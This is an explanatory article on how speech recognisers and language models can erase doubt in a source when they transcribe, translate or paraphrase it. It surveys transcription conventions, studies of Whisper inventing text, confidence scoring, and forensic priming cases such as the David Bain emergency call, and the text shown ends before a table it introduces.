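# Do language models erase source uncertainty when they transcribe, translate or paraphrase?

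## What uncertainty in a source is and how it is marked

Source uncertainty is doubt already present in speech or writing before anyone transcribes, translates, paraphrases or summarises it. A witness may say "I think" before giving a name. A passing lorry may drown out a word on a recording. A sentence may have two readings that the context doesn't settle. People now use software for much of this work. A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, produces translations, paraphrases and summaries. Both can write smooth, complete sentences from a poor source, so someone who reads only the output may not be able to tell that the source was uncertain.

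Uncertainty preservation means that the output expresses the same doubt about the same claim as the source does. Certainty inflation means that the output expresses more certainty than the source, and certainty deflation that it expresses less. Take this invented statement, from an imaginary voice recording:

> I think Mark phoned Daniel when he reached the [unintelligible].

The speaker hedges with "I think". Nobody can make out the last word. And "he" could be Mark or Daniel.

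### Doubt that the speaker states

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) draws on several decades of linguistics to classify hedges and their opposites. Some hedges, such as "about" or "somewhat", make the content of a claim less precise. Others, such as "I think" or "I believe", lower the speaker's commitment to the claim without changing its content. Boosters such as "undoubtedly" strengthen commitment, as do factive verbs such as "know" and "realise", which presuppose that what follows is true. Changing only the verb can therefore change the certainty of a sentence. For example, "she realises the bridge is closed" presupposes that the bridge is closed, but "she believes the bridge is closed" does not.

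Evidentials are words or grammatical forms that show how the speaker knows something, such as "I heard", "I saw" or "according to Wikipedia". Zhou and colleagues count them as either weakening or supporting a claim, since naming a source can do either. A summary that turns "I heard the bridge is closed" into "the bridge is closed" presents hearsay as fact, even though the original contained no "maybe" or "possibly".

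In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to read short answers containing phrases of varying confidence and mark the lowest and highest probability that each phrase conveyed. Their ranges were on average 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest phrases than the other groups did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest. Only seven to ten people per language supplied usable answers, and a language model composed the phrases, so some of the differences between languages may come from the phrases rather than the readers. Still, a translator looking for an exact equivalent of "probably" is matching one imprecise range of probabilities to another.

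Hedges are also common in ordinary talk. For *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded 18 pairs of strangers solving puzzles in the video game Portal 2. More than 40% of the 24,500 utterances contained hedging. That figure is rough because the language model GPT-4o did the labelling, and people themselves agree poorly on how certain a speaker is. When four annotators labelled a sample of 176 utterances for certainty, their agreement was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was the lowest score of the five features they labelled, and it did not improve when they could hear and watch the recording.

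### Doubt about what the words are

The speaker in the invented example presumably knew what Mark or Daniel had reached, but the recording left the last word in doubt. An unintelligible segment is a stretch of recorded speech whose words a careful listener cannot make out, and illegible handwriting is the written equivalent. In the Text Encoding Initiative's *The XML Version of the TEI Guidelines*, which scholars use to prepare digital editions, one "unclear" tag covers both, and the editor can add a reason such as "faded" or "passing truck".

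Transcribers of speech often distinguish between causes of uncertainty. For *VAANI*, a corpus of speech from 165 Indian districts, Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues (2026) had transcribers write "unintelligible" when the speaker's manner of speaking made the words unclear, and "inaudible" when the cause was noise, low volume or a poor recording. But these labels have no standard meaning, so readers need to know which rules the transcriber followed. *Non-Speech Notation*, a 2025 help page for commercial transcribers, uses "inaudible" for moments when no sound comes through, such as when a caller's microphone cuts out but their lips still move.

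Transcribers often have some idea of an unclear word, and they can mark that too. In the transcripts of the Portal 2 games, parentheses around a word, as in "(on)", mean that the transcriber has a decent guess. A slash separates two guesses, as in "(on/in)". Empty parentheses mean that someone spoke but the transcriber has no guess. Conversation analysts, who study in detail how people talk to each other, use nearly the same system. The reference entry *uncertain transcription* includes a real case in which the transcriber wrote down both a drawn-out "but" and a drawn-out "good" for a very soft utterance, unable to decide between them even though they would be very different replies.

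Other conventions mark uncertainty in more detail. In *Transcribing Conventions*, an appendix on recordings of President Kennedy's conversations, a number gives the length in seconds of a stretch that can't be transcribed. In *Doubts, Comments and Editorial Additions*, which deals with handwritten documents, editors rate the certainty of a doubtful reading as low, medium or high and add an explanation.

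Under the Baylor University Institute for Oral History's *Style Guide* (2018), a transcriber who can't make out a passage plays it louder or slower, then asks someone else to listen, before marking it as uncertain. If an educated guess is possible, the transcriber underlines it and adds two question marks, as in "Maryville(??) or Maryfield(??)". If nobody can guess, the transcriber abstains, which means giving no words for the segment and marking the gap, here with a blank line of roughly the right length.

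Human transcribers work under pressure to keep such marks rare. US federal courts consider an incomplete record unacceptable, and the *Transcript Format* rules in the Guide to Judiciary Policy allow "inaudible" or "indiscernible" only when transcription is impossible. According to the commercial help page, clients dislike a transcript full of such tags, though a tag is better than invented text. In VAANI, a segment is invalid if more than a quarter of its words carry one of the two marks. That rule is sensible for a speech corpus, but it leaves the accepted transcripts with no examples of what to write when most of a recording is unclear.

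Hedges get less protection than gaps. CCOHR, Columbia University's centre for oral history research, tells its transcribers to generally omit habitual phrases, such as "I guess", "kind of" and "sort of". These can be verbal habit, but sometimes they are the only sign that a speaker is unsure, and a reader of the cleaned transcript cannot tell which kind was removed. The guide does keep explicit doubt, as when a speaker gives a birth year as "nineteen fifty—I want to say seven, but I'm not sure". The federal court rules handle the problem better, because transcribers normally leave out stutters and other verbal tics but must include them whenever leaving them out could change the meaning. Under either set of rules, an edited human transcript is not automatically a safe standard for judging how a machine treats hedges, because the editor may already have deleted some.

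### Wording with more than one meaning

A source is ambiguous when it supports two or more distinct readings. This can happen even when every word is clear and the speaker has no doubt. The speaker in the example knows who "he" refers to, but the listener can't tell.

Oral historians sometimes resolve an ambiguity for their readers, and good practice is to mark where they have done so. One of CCOHR's examples reads "Bill swore to George that he [Bill] hadn't taken his [George's] money." The brackets separate the editor's interpretation from what the speaker said, so a reader can reject it. If the editor had replaced the pronouns with names, readers could not tell that the sentence had been ambiguous.

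All three kinds of doubt can disappear in one short rewrite. These versions of the example are invented too:

| Output | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | I think Mark phoned Daniel when he reached the [unintelligible]. | Mark phoned Daniel when he reached the station. |
| French translation | Je crois que Mark a appelé Daniel quand il est arrivé à [mot inintelligible]. | Mark a appelé Daniel quand celui-ci est arrivé à la gare. |
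| Paraphrase | The speaker believes, without being sure, that Mark rang Daniel when one of the two men reached [unintelligible]. | When Daniel got to the station, Mark called him. |

The unfaithful transcript drops the hedge and adds a station, but it keeps the ambiguous "he". The unfaithful translation also resolves the ambiguity, because "celui-ci" refers to Daniel. The faithful translation uses "il", which can refer to either man, as "he" can. It also has no article before the gap, because a French article would indicate the gender or number of a word that nobody heard. The faithful paraphrase is clumsy. Anyone asked for clear, concise prose would be tempted to improve it, but nearly every improvement would remove some of the uncertainty.

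### The model's doubt and the source's doubt

A model's uncertainty about its own output is different from doubt expressed in the source. Terranova and colleagues distinguish between a model's internal confidence, the confidence expressed in its wording, and the confidence readers perceive. They estimate internal confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers or from how often repeated attempts agree. All three kinds of confidence concern the model's own answers. When a language model summarises a medical report that contains "possible pneumonia", it may assign a very high probability to the word "possible", but that word expresses the doctor's doubt, which the model has to copy into the summary.

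When a recogniser divides its probability between "station" and "stadium", the cause may be a muffled recording or a gap in the recogniser's training. If the recording is muffled, the split is information about the source that a good transcript would include. Training gaps can be regional. Pulikodan and colleagues trained versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on Hindi from single Indian states, and found that each tended to do better on speech from nearby states than from distant ones. An accent that a recogniser handles badly may be clear to a neighbour of the speaker. The VAANI team addressed this problem for human transcribers by requiring them to come from the same district as the recording. It also gave speech in a language the transcriber did not know a separate label from "unintelligible" and "inaudible". A recogniser's probability alone does not distinguish these causes,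 so low confidence is a reason to listen again and does not prove that the words are unrecoverable.

Word error rate, the usual score for recognisers, doesn't measure any of this. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a cleaner copy of the invented recording showed that the last word was "stadium", the speaker would have said ten words. The unfaithful transcript in the table, with two words missing and one wrong, would have an error rate of 30%. A transcript that kept "I think" and guessed "station" would score 10%, and so would one that marked the gap, because it would be missing one word. A transcript that kept "I think" and guessed "stadium" would score zero. A one-word guess therefore never has a higher error rate than a marked gap, and sometimes has a lower one.

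Word error rate measures how far a transcript is from a reference transcript, and the reference can itself be wrong or overconfident. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project on speech recognition in more than 1,600 languages, discarded samples with rates above cut-offs ranging from 150% to 250%. In the examples it prints, the human transcript was faulty and the recogniser's text was closer to the audio.

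### Certainty, truth and calibration

Expressed certainty is also separate from truth. If a summary changes a radiologist's "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", it inflates the certainty of the report, even if the patient turns out to have pneumonia. Conversely, a faithful translation of a confident false claim is also confident and false. Checking a rewrite against the facts will therefore miss some inflation, which only a comparison with the source can find.

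Calibration, a third property, is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statement is right. A forecaster who says "70% likely" is well calibrated if about seven in ten such forecasts come true. Terranova and colleagues found that when models answered multiple-choice questions, the confidence figures they stated were worse calibrated than the probabilities they assigned internally. This is a flaw in how models report their own confidence, and fixing it would not by itself make them preserve the uncertainty in a source. Even if a badly calibrated doctor writes "possible" before every diagnosis, including the obvious ones, a summary should keep the word.

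## What speech recognisers write when the audio is unclear

A speech recogniser looks for the most probable words and usually prints them without indicating how probable they were. For clear speech this rarely matters. The best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers, had word error rates of about 4.4% on 25 November 2026 (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, 2026). But the leaderboard covers only error rate and speed, so it doesn't show what a system writes when nobody can make out the words.

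### From sound to words

Older recognisers had separate parts for sounds, pronunciations and language. They chose the word sequence W with the highest value of

P(sound | W) × P(W)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the recording. The second measures how likely people are to say those words at all.

Suppose "station" is ten times as likely as "stadium" after "he reached the" (the numbers here are invented). If the speaker clearly says "stadium", the sound might fit that word a thousand times better, so "stadium" wins by 100 to 1. If a lorry drowns out the word, the noise fits both about equally well, and "station" wins by 10 to 1 only because it is the more common word, without any support from the recording.

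Most modern recognisers are "end-to-end": a single neural network learns to turn sound into text from recordings paired with transcripts. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. A recogniser like Whisper works roughly like this:

1. Software cuts the recording into short slices and measures the energy at different frequencies in each.
2. An encoder turns the slices into lists of numbers that represent the speech sounds.
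3. A decoder writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the encoder's output and the text so far. One English version of Whisper has a vocabulary of 51,865 tokens.
4. The software takes the most probable token, or keeps several candidate sentences going and takes the best one at the end. It stops when the winning token is the one that ends the transcript.

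The probability of a whole transcript is a product:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | sound) = P(w₁ | sound) × P(w₂ | w₁, sound) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, sound)

Every token after the first depends on the earlier text as well as on the sound, so the decoder can keep producing plausible text when the sound is weak or missing, as Shankar, Wang and colleagues explain in *AURA* (2026). For each token, the decoder gives more weight to some slices of the recording than to others. In clear speech, the weight moves steadily forward through the recording. When it spreads thinly over many slices, stays on one slice or jumps about, the text is more likely to come from patterns of language than from the speaker.

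The recogniser's token probabilities at each step add up to 100%, so some token always ranks highest. A word chosen with a probability of 30% looks the same in the transcript as one chosen with 99%. A mark such as "[unintelligible]" is also a string of tokens, and a recogniser is unlikely to produce it unless its training transcripts used it in similar places.

Training transcripts often follow different conventions about what to write down. Wagner (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, describes how some collections include "um", laughter and false starts while others leave them out. Training can therefore reward a recogniser for writing a sound in one recording and penalise it for writing the same sound in another. In version 2.0 of the recogniser CrisperWhisper, Wagner puts a tag before each training transcript to show which conventions it follows, so a user can ask for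 a verbatim transcript or a cleaned one. Marks for unclear words would presumably cause the same conflict if only some of the transcripts used them.

A recogniser can also leave out a word that it has detected internally. *UMAI* (2026) tested Qwen3-ASR, a recent recogniser from Alibaba, on recordings containing 3,072 instances of the fillers "uh" and "um". The recogniser transcribed 704 of them correctly, or 22.9%. In layers 17 to 19 of the network, the filler ranked above the next word at most positions, but the next word ranked higher by the output. An "um" can also signal doubt, though less strongly than "I think".

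People can restore what recognisers leave out. For *InterView-C* (2026), a collection of survey interviews in German, annotators corrected drafts from CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper adapted specifically for verbatim transcription. They changed about 9.1% of the words, added about four in five of the filled pauses in the corrected transcripts, and wrote "[unknown]" where they could not understand a word. Developers could use transcripts like these to train a recogniser to mark gaps, as long as they keep the marks in the training data.

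### Words for speech that nobody could understand

Harrington and her co-authors tested an earlier version of CrisperWhisper under good conditions. The speakers were 13 British men aged 19 to 29, from Bradford and Leicester, who spoke English with regional accents. Some came from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds. Each man wore his own microphone at the neck while chatting with a partner in a quiet room. The researchers cut out about five minutes of each man's speech without any other voices, about 65 minutes in total.

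All three researchers corrected the recogniser's output in turn, and Harrington then reviewed it several more times. In 69 places they could not reliably interpret the speech. CrisperWhisper had written words in 57 of these places (83%) and had left out the speech in the other 12 without marking a gap. Some of the words it wrote may be right, since the researchers could not check them, but the transcript did not mark any of them as uncertain.

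The researchers excluded these 69 places from the rest of their analysis. In the speech that they could understand, they counted 1,341 errors, affecting around 10% of the transcripts:

| Type of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 59% | "Bradford" became "Brazil" |
| Deletion | 37% | "haven't had the thrill of putting lights on" became "haven't had the" |
| Insertion | 4% | "for long time" became "for a long time" |

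They counted a mishearing that spanned several words as one substitution. For instance, they counted "some of us" for "summer's" as one error, although it would be three under the usual word error rate. The longest deletion was eleven seconds of speech, or about 50 words.

For each substitution, they judged whether the original meaning survived, whether the new words made sense in context, and how similar they sounded to the real ones. The meaning was lost in 88.5% of cases. About half of the substitutions made no sense, so a careful reader could notice them. The more dangerous ones were the 26.5%, roughly three a minute, that made sense and sounded like the real words but changed the meaning. In one, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

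The recogniser did not always get the same name right. It wrote "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13.

Several errors turned broken speech into finished sentences. One man said "I don't know", broke off, and began again with "pop culture is". The recogniser added a "what", which gave "I don't know what pop culture is", so he seemed to be admitting ignorance. Harrington, in *Written evidence (POL0002)*, gave a similar example to a House of Lords committee. A speaker said "He does a cooki- he does cooking now", and the recogniser wrote "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." Harrington explained that a recogniser may produce a plausible reading of the sounds in an unfinished word. A human transcriber can write the fragment with a dash.

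The study covers only one recogniser and a narrow group of speakers, and its judgements about meaning are partly subjective. The researchers also missed several errors in their first rounds of correction, despite their training in phonetics, because reading a transcript can change what a listener hears. There may therefore be more than 69 unintelligible places, since a plausible machine guess could have led them to think an unclear passage was clear.

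### The same noisy recording, several different transcripts

Loakes (2024), in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, tested eight commercial systems, most of them in their 2023 versions, on 44.2 seconds of a band rehearsal. One woman and three men talk over each other and their instruments, at varying distances from the phone recording them. The reference transcript has 116 words. Loakes could rely on it because she had the accompanying video and one of the speakers had checked the words. Secret recordings in criminal cases can rarely be verified this way.

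Four of the results are below. The counts of right and wrong words are calculated from the percentages Loakes reports. The error rate is the share of the 116 words that the system did not write correctly.

| System | Words written | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, March 2023 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 82% |
| Sonix | 53 | 20 | 33 | 83% |
| Descript, August 2023 | 59 | 31 | 28 | 73% |
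| Whisper, June 2023 | 80 | 58 | 22 | 50% |

Whisper's March transcript and Sonix's have almost the same error rate, though by Loakes's count Whisper's contains no wrong words and Sonix's contains 33. Whisper's June transcript has by far the lowest error rate, but more than a quarter of its text is wrong. Someone who wants the gist of a rehearsal would choose the June transcript, but the March one might do less harm in court.

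The March transcript, however, is misleading in a different way. It contains only the woman's speech, drawn from different parts of the recording, and doesn't mark where the rest is missing. At one point she said "I mean this song I think is OK no it's relatively OK", then something about starting from the top of the set, and only then "just marking it out". The transcript has "It's relatively okay. I'm just marking it out. What do you think?", which looks like continuous speech and leaves out her "I think" and the point where she corrected herself. The count of no errors is also slightly generous, because the reference transcript has no "I'm" before "just marking it out".

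The wrong words in the other transcripts are often fluent. Someone in the band asked, "You gonna give us a hand signal or tell us what you do". Sonix wrote, "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?" Whisper's versions of another question, "What about what about another big drum fill", changed from run to run:

| Whisper run | What it wrote |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | nothing |
| June 2023, both file types | "What about now being comfortable?" |
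| August 2023, .wav file | "What about another big drum fill?" |
| August 2023, .mp3 file | "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" |

The two August versions came from the same recording in different file formats. Only one is right, and readers can't tell which from the text. The cause of the other changes is unclear, because Loakes had the March run done directly but used a third-party app for the later ones, so the settings may have differed as well as the model.

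Sonix did warn users that accuracy might be low, and Google Cloud refused to process the file. Such warnings apply to the whole recording, though, and can get lost when someone copies the text into another document.

In an earlier test on the same recording, reported in *Does Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Have a Role in the Transcription*, Loakes (2022) found that older systems' failures were mostly easy to see. One system returned an error message, and Descript wrote only three words, "yes", "yeah" and "okay". Loakes later remarked that such a poor result could arguably be useful in forensic work, since so short a transcript contains almost nothing false. Another program, which labels stretches of sound, marked the question "are we fine to go there" as non-human noise. When Loakes had it align the correct transcript with the recording, it placed "from the top" over drumming and laughter.

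People find this recording hard too. Loakes cites an experiment in which 40 people transcribed part of the same rehearsal, and the best 11 got between 50% and 62% of the words right. By that standard, Whisper's June result was respectable for 2023. These tests used one recording and systems that are now three years old, so they are little evidence of how accurate a current recogniser would be.

### Text where nobody spoke

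Recordings without speech make a cleaner test, because any words in the transcript must be invented. Researchers usually call such text a hallucination.

The problem became widely known through tests of Whisper in 2023, reported in *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran 13,140 short recordings through it twice, including some from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They then looked for places where the two transcripts differed and contained extra text. After someone said "pick the bread and peanut butter", for example, Whisper added part of a recipe on the first run and a different recipe on the second. The researchers checked by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. About 38% of the invented passages contained something harmful, such as violence or made-up details about a person.

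One speaker describing a picture said that a boy was going to take the umbrella, with the hedge "I'm not sure exactly". Whisper kept those words, then added a passage about a "terror knife" and several killings. A transcript can therefore preserve a speaker's hedge and still be badly wrong about what they said.

Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of recordings, against 1.2% for other speakers) and in recordings with longer stretches without speech. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, they found no comparable inventions. The comparison favours the other companies, because the researchers had picked those recordings for Whisper's failures. In December 2023, after an update that skipped silences, Whisper still invented text for 12 of the 187.

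In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues tested a later version, Whisper large-v3, on 301,317 files of noises, silence and other sounds without speech. It wrote words for 40.3% of them. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of the invented transcripts. Another common one credited a subtitling community. The researchers attribute this to training on video transcripts. If the captions say "thanks for watching" while the sound is only music or silence, the model learns to associate those words with that kind of sound.

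The length of a recording also affected how often Whisper invented text. In a smaller experiment with 200 sounds, it did so for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips. The same sound cut to a different length often produced different words.

More recent recognisers also write text when there is no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of files containing only noise, and FunASR for 29.3%. In Shankar and colleagues' test, unmodified Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 89% of clips of city sounds such as drills and sirens. The two tests' percentages can't be compared with each other or with the 40.3%, because the sounds and settings differed. For instance, the city clips average less than four seconds, and very short clips gave some of the worst results in the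 2025 study.

Researchers still don't fully understand where invented text comes from. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) switched off one encoder block at a time in two NVIDIA recognisers that work differently from Whisper. Removing a block from the middle changed little. Removing the last one ruined the output, and in one recogniser almost none of the transcripts shared even a four-word sequence with what the speaker had said. But the result was gibberish or endless repetition. A language model used to judge the transcripts found no fluent inventions among 354 outputs from this and related experiments. Breaking the link between text and sound is therefore not enough to produce a convincing false sentence, and the study doesn't establish where such sentences originate.

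Fluent inventions were also rare when the NVIDIA recognisers ran normally. In one example, the damaged recording was about birds that "still look like a dinosaur", but the recogniser wrote about "her" and produced the phrase "look like a diamond sword".

### How far confidence scores help

Recognisers calculate a probability for every token, and software can combine these into a score for each word and highlight the low-scoring words. Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pisets*, using Whisper on seven Russian lectures, each 20 to 40 minutes long. Marking about 5% of the words caught 35% of the wrong ones, whereas random marking would have caught about 5%. Someone correcting a long transcript would therefore save time by starting with the highlighted words. However, the method misses about two-thirds of the wrong words, and it can't flag a word that the recogniser left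 out.

Confidence scores become less reliable as noise increases. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested Whisper on 400 sentences at 29 levels of noise. In moderate noise, its accuracy and confidence both fell, and the scores stayed fairly well calibrated. In the worst conditions, where the noise was between 3 and 63 times as powerful as the speech, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong even though Whisper had given them a probability of at least 70%. This figure excludes obvious hallucinations.

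They measured calibration by sorting tokens into ten groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all tokens) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A calibration error of zero is perfect. To reduce the error, they trained a small program to find tokens that were probably overconfident and flatten their probabilities. Flattening at a setting of 2, for example, turns a choice of 90% against 10% into 75% against 25%. In heavy noise, the calibration error fell from 0.086 to 0.036, and the share of confidently wrong tokens fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. Flattening doesn't change which word ranks first, so it doesn't help a user who sees only the text.

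Fluent errors can score highly because the recogniser calculates each word's probability given the words before it. Suppose it gives "thanks" a probability of 30% over a stretch of silence, then gives "for" 95% and "watching" 98%. (These numbers are invented too.) Only the first word was doubtful, and the other two were very likely once it was written, so the geometric mean for the phrase is about 65%.

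*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) explains that Whisper's built-in filter removes a passage only if the estimated chance that nobody is speaking is high and the average token probability is low. Invented text often meets neither condition, so it stays in the transcript.

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, tested how well Whisper's confidence values detect invented text in real speech. Human annotators had found invented text in 858 of 3,611 Whisper transcripts of business recordings, or nearly 24%. This is far above the 1.4% in *Careless Whisper*, partly because it includes single added words as well as whole phrases. A detector using the confidence values scored only 23.6% on F1, which combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of problems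 it found. A detector that read the decoder's internal states scored 65.5%, without needing a correct transcript to compare with. As with the missing "ums", the network contained useful information that did not appear in the transcript. All the detectors compared missed some of the same cases, nearly all of them single small words such as "was" or "the".

Comparing the transcripts of two systems, or of two runs of the same system, is another way to detect uncertainty. Sayed and colleagues found that their two recognisers disagreed on 95.3% of recordings with gaps of noise. But they also disagreed on 66.9% of clean recordings, so a disagreement somewhere in a sentence is weak evidence of uncertainty, and a useful comparison has to go word by word. Bondarenko and colleagues compared Whisper word by word with a second recogniser and with its own output on slowed-down audio. Neither comparison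 was reliably better than Whisper's own scores.

Two systems can also make the same mistake. In Loakes's test, somebody at the rehearsal asked "yea nay care", and both Descript and one of the Whisper runs wrote "Gay, no? Gay?" Anyone using one system to check the other would have accepted the error.

### Teaching a recogniser to leave a gap

Recognisers can learn to write nothing when a recording contains no speech. Shankar and colleagues gave Whisper about 105 hours of speech-free audio, paired with empty transcripts, and trained a small set of adjustments to the part of the decoder that uses the audio. The share of city-sound clips with invented words fell from 89% to 1.9%, while the error rate on clear speech rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.3%. More training reduced the share of clips with invented words to 0.9% but raised the error rate on clear speech to 4.4%. The system in *Whisper-Aware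 LLM*, trained to estimate how uncertain the signal is, wrote text for only 4.5% of noise-only files.

A simpler fix is to run a speech detector first and pass on only the parts that contain a voice. When Barański and colleagues mixed ordinary speech with other sounds, a good detector cut the share of transcripts with detectable invented text from about 21% to 0.2%. These methods suit silence and background noise, where an empty transcript is correct. But a mumbled sentence contains a voice, so a speech detector should let it through. A recogniser that then writes nothing leaves out speech, as CrisperWhisper did with its 12 missing passages.

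Audio-capable language models accept written instructions as well as sound, so users can tell them directly what to do with unclear speech. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of accented conversation, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce its reference transcripts. The researchers had found Gemini's transcripts closer to the intended speech than those of professional annotators, especially for local foods and band names that the annotators did not know. They told the model to produce one transcript that kept "um" and false starts, a second that corrected them, and a yes-or-no flag for whether the audio was comprehensible. If it was not, the model was to return empty transcripts.

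Unlike an empty transcript alone, the flag shows that there is a gap. But it applies to a whole utterance, so it cannot mark one lost word, such as the place that Mark or Daniel reached, in an otherwise clear sentence.

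## How a supplied transcript changes what people hear

Reading a transcript can change what a person hears in the recording, an effect called priming. If an automatic transcript has "station" where a lorry drowned out the speaker, someone checking it against the recording may hear "station" quite clearly. The recording is then no longer an independent test of the transcript, and the checker still doesn't learn that the word was uncertain.

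Most of the research concerns secret recordings in criminal trials. In *Why "Ad Hoc Experts" Should Not Provide Transcripts of Indistinct Forensic Audio*, the forensic speech scientists French and Fraser (2018) explain why priming works. Speech reaches the ear as a continuous stream of sound, which the listener's brain divides into words. The sound alone often doesn't contain enough information to identify the words, so listeners unconsciously draw on what they know about the speaker, the topic and the situation. Similarly, a speech recogniser weighs the sound against the words people are likely to say.

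Listeners' expectations are usually right, and priming helps them follow speech quickly. A hint about the topic can prime them, and suggesting specific words has a much stronger effect. Either way, listeners feel they are simply hearing what is there, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. French and Fraser therefore define indistinct audio as audio that people with different expectations hear differently, and a primed listener may not find such audio hard to hear.

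### The David Bain call

In 1994 a young New Zealander, David Bain, made an emergency call to report that he had found his parents and siblings murdered at home. Police suspected him within days, and the following year a court convicted him of the murders and sentenced him to life in prison. The call lasts about a minute and most of it is easy to understand. Nobody at the trial noticed anything special about four seconds of heavy breathing in it.

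Bain won a retrial, which took place in 2009. While digitising the recording of the call for the retrial, a police officer thought he heard the words "I shot the prick" in the breathing. The prosecution wanted to play the call to the jury as an admission of guilt, with those words in the transcript.

Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the officer had misheard, but disagreed about what the four seconds contained. Some tentatively suggested "I can't breathe". Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) point out in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* that there may be no words there at all. After long legal argument, the court had the passage cut from the recording and left out of the transcript. The jury found Bain not guilty.

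Hardly anyone except the officer has heard "I shot the prick" without being prompted. Fraser and Kinoshita think such interpretations usually come from what investigators know about a case. If so, a transcript can turn an investigator's suspicion into what looks like independent evidence for it.

### Testing the phrase on other listeners

The recording became public after the retrial, which allowed Fraser and two colleagues to test what might have happened if the jury had seen the officer's version. In their experiment, published in 2011, 190 participants listened to the whole call, knew about the murders, and received several kinds of evidence in stages, including the police transcript. Then they gave a "verdict" on the caller.

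Without prompting, almost nobody heard the officer's phrase, while about a third heard "I can't breathe". After seeing the police transcript, many participants heard the officer's phrase, and they tended to keep hearing it even after learning of evidence that the transcript was wrong. The transcript also significantly affected their verdicts.

In their 2021 experiment, Fraser and Kinoshita left out the story. The 50 participants were students at the Australian National University, most of them taking an introductory course in forensic linguistics. They listened to a 15-second extract as often as they liked, with a transcript of the lines before and after the breathing.

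1. First, they listened without any suggestion and wrote down the words they heard, if any.
2. Next, they read that "some people think they hear" a particular phrase, listened again, and answered whether the caller might have said it.
3. Finally, they did the same with a second phrase.

Half of them saw "I shot the prick" first and "I can't breathe" second. The others saw the phrases in the opposite order.

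Nobody heard "I shot the prick" in the first step, but about half of each group accepted it after it was suggested. In the group that saw this suggestion first, nearly all who accepted it were confident, yet all but one changed their minds when they read the second suggestion, "I can't breathe". In the other group, 21 of the 25 students had just accepted "I can't breathe" when they read "I shot the prick".

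Before any suggestion, 19 of the 50 people (38%) heard no words. That fell to seven (14%) after the first suggestion and six (12%) after the second. "No words" may be the right answer, and many of the 19 had been confident in it.

In the second and third steps, the students were asked whether the caller "might" have said the phrase. A "yes" is weaker than a report of hearing it, so "about half" may overstate how many would have written those words themselves. The experiment also had no group that listened three times without a suggestion, so it can't show how much opinions shift through repeated listening alone. But it is hard to believe that repeated listening alone would have led half the students to "I shot the prick", when none of them had offered it at first.

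Fraser and Kinoshita also argue that a wrong suggestion makes listeners less open to a better one. When "I can't breathe" came first, 21 of 25 students accepted it, but only 17 of 25 did when it came after "I shot the prick". The paper reports no significant differences between the groups. The larger 2011 experiment gives the idea some further support, because it found a similar effect even among people who had rejected the officer's phrase.

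### A phrase made up for an experiment

In another murder case, in Australia, the police transcript of a secret recording included the words "at the start we made a pact". *Specifying Challenges in Transcribing Covert Recordings* (Love and Wright, 2021) reports that the defendant received a 30-year sentence for taking part in a joint criminal enterprise. Fraser later examined the recording and concluded that the phrase was wrong. Many hundreds of people have listened to the recording in her research, and none has heard anything like the "pact" phrase without first seeing it.

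Fraser (2017), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, compared this phrase with one she had invented, "Adelaide bank account". She chose it because a few syllables elsewhere in the recording vaguely suggest it to some listeners. The 76 participants, all native English speakers with average or better hearing, listened to one minute of whispered speech with background noise.

The listeners first transcribed whatever they could. Nearly all of them (93%) heard the word "money" in the third quarter of the recording, but they agreed on little else. For the same few seconds, different people wrote about a barbecue, a garden shed, mortgages and the Amish.

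Software then divided the participants at random into two groups and asked each group to find one of the phrases. All 37 people looking for "Adelaide bank account" found it in the expected place. Of these, 25 said that they definitely heard it and 12 that they thought they did. In the other group, six people definitely heard the "pact" phrase in the expected place and five thought they did, which makes 11 of 39, or 28%. (The paper's discussion puts the figure at 31%, but this doesn't match its own counts.)

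Most participants then chose to transcribe the recording again. Because each group had seen only one of the phrases, it can serve as a comparison for the other. The table shows how many people wrote each phrase in full in the expected place:

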